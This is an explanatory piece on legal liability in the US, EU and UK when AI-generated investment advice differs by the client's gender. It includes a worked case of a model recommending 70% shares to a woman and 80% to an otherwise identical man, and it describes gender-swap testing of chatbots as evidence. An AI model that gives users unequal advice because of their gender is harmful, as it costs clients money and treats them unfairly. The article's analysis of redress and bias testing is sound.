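In the US, a company is an investment adviser if it is in the business of advising people about securities for compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that genuine publishers of impersonal investment newsletters did not have to register as advisers. A chatbot that tailors its answer to someone's age and savings looks less like a newsletter, but how the law applies to general-purpose chatbots is unsettled. The SEC has long required robo-advisers, online services that build portfolios automatically, to meet the ordinary duties of an adviser.

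The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, and withdrew it in June 2025. The rule targeted systems that put the firm's interests ahead of the client's, and would not have dealt directly with stereotypes. It also would not have applied to every company with a chatbot.

ESMA warned investors in March 2025 about relying on public AI tools, which may have no duty to act in their interest. The European Commission has dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims over harm caused by AI. The EU's new product liability law covers software sold from 9 December 2026, but it excludes purely financial losses and discrimination.

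### A 45-year-old woman who wants to take risk

Suppose a woman of 45 has $200,000 to invest for 20 years and tells an advice firm that she has a high risk tolerance. The firm's model recommends named funds that put 70% of her money in shares. For a man with the same profile, it recommends funds that put 80% in shares. If shares return 5 percentage points a year more than the other assets, she can expect to end up with roughly 9% less than he does.

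In the US, the firm could argue that 70% is reasonable for someone who wants a lot of risk, since a client can have more than one suitable portfolio under the rules. The man's result is still useful evidence, because if changing only "woman" to "man" raises the answer to 80%, the firm will struggle to show that her investment profile produced the 70%. If the model had recommended 30%, she could challenge the advice without comparing it with the man's.

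In the EU and the UK, she could also bring a discrimination claim, which would centre on how the firm treated her compared with the man. Once she had shown facts that suggest discrimination, the firm would have to prove that it had not discriminated. Repeated label-swap tests could provide those facts.

| Place | If a regulated firm gave the advice | If a general chatbot gave it |
|---|---|---|
| US | The firm, under SEC or FINRA rules and possibly state discrimination law | The developer, if a court treats it as an adviser or state law applies |
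| EU | The firm, under MiFID II and national equality law | The developer, possibly under equality law, and under MiFID II if it provides regulated advice |
| UK | The firm, under FCA rules and the Equality Act | The developer, possibly under the Equality Act, but not FCA rules on the FCA's present view |

The firm can't pass its responsibility to the company that supplied the model. EconoTimes reports that the FCA holds firms responsible for AI services from third parties, although a firm might recover some of its losses from the supplier under their contract. A UK client could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service without going to court. In the US, Regulation Best Interest gives customers no new right to sue, so a client would more likely bring a claim against a broker through arbitration.

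Equality law may apply to a general chatbot even where financial regulation doesn't, because it covers services to the public, whether free or paid. But a claim would be uncertain, because the developer might be based abroad or argue that its answers fall under the exceptions for media content. Mills notes that consumer protection law may sometimes provide redress for harm from AI outside the FCA's remit, but the user would have to pursue it without the ombudsman.

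Evidence would be easier to get from a regulated firm than from a general chatbot, because EU and UK advisers normally have to explain to the client in writing why a recommendation suits them. A chatbot has no such duty, but its user could repeat the question with only the gender changed. If the chatbot's replies varied as much as GPT-5.2's, fewer than ten answers for each gender would usually be enough to show a ten-point gap.
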